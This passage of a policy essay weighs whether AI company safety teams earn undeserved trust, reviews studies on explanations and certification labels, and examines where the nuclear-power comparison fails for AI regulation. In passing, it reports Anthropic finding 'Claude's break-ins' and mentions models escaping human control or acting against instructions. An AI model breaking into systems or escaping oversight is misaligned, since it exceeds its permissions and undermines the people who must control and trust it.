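Some opponents of AI development would reject such an exemption, arguing that safety research makes a dangerous business look responsible. A company with a respected safety team can more easily recruit idealistic staff, reassure regulators and sell its products, then use the proceeds to keep building more powerful models. OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they were concerned about dangerous AI. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher quoted by Transformer, compared AI companies to the oil industry. If people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong."

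Safety researchers can reply that the companies would carry on without them, with fewer people looking for problems. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins because its staff searched for them. But the critics question whether companies like Anthropic would have grown so large without a reputation for safety, and no one can observe what would have happened without one.

An AI company's safety team gives outsiders a real reason for confidence if it can delay a release, publish bad news and get the computers it needs. A team without these powers may improve the company's reputation more than its models. Governments could also pay for more safety research outside the companies. That would partly answer the objection that safety teams bring companies undeserved respect, but it would not satisfy critics who think any safety research makes more powerful AI easier to accept.

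### Whether oversight raises trust, and whether it should

Several experiments have tested whether giving people information about an AI system or algorithm makes them trust it more. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students whose classmates had graded their essays, with an algorithm adjusting the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they read an explanation of the adjustment. When they were also shown the detailed marks behind the grade, the explanation no longer helped.

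Visible oversight can also help. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people about certification labels, which tell users that an auditor has checked an AI system. The labels raised people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially for important decisions such as medical ones. But the participants judged imaginary situations, and the study could not test what would happen after a certified system failed in public.

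Neither result means that people should trust AI more. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people solving problems with an AI system's advice were more likely to accept the advice when the system explained it, whether it was right or wrong. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people used a model to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

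A government that judged its AI policy by the level of public trust could therefore succeed with labels and explanations that made nobody safer. INPO, by contrast, probably made reactors safer but kept its ratings from the public. A better aim is for people to trust safe systems more than unsafe ones. Publishing inspection results could help, provided inspectors sometimes fail a product and the public can see when they do. Some companies' ratings would then fall, and trust in AI as a whole might fall too.

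### Where the nuclear comparison stops

Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from nuclear power, but AI differs from it in important ways. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, most of them about weapons, arms control or international bodies. According to many of these works, AI is software with many uses, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would find it harder to detect than uranium. Governments also have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to their view of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

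Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear technology can be useful even where a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The comparison can give people words to describe a problem, warn them about policies that failed, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

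Some writers want AI developers to prove that the risks of their systems are below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from the failure rates of pumps and valves, though their estimates may be too optimistic. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will escape human control. Until they have one, a strict demand for proof could work as an indefinite ban, much like the Philippine court's demand for "proof of safety" for Golden Rice. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may welcome that result, but lawmakers should know before they vote that the requirement could amount to a ban.

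Nuclear history is also a poor guide to how a single disaster would affect AI. Just Security warns that a disaster could set AI back the way Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power, and cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. But American reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, mostly for economic reasons. An AI disaster might do less damage to an industry with strong demand for its products.

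The most important difference between these cases and AI may be what people keep using when they block something new. Countries that stopped building reactors relied on older reactors and coal, which were more dangerous than new reactors. With AI, the newer model may be the more dangerous one, because it can do more harm if someone misuses it or it acts against its instructions. A halt on new models could therefore leave people with the safer option, unless developers would have made the next model easier to control.
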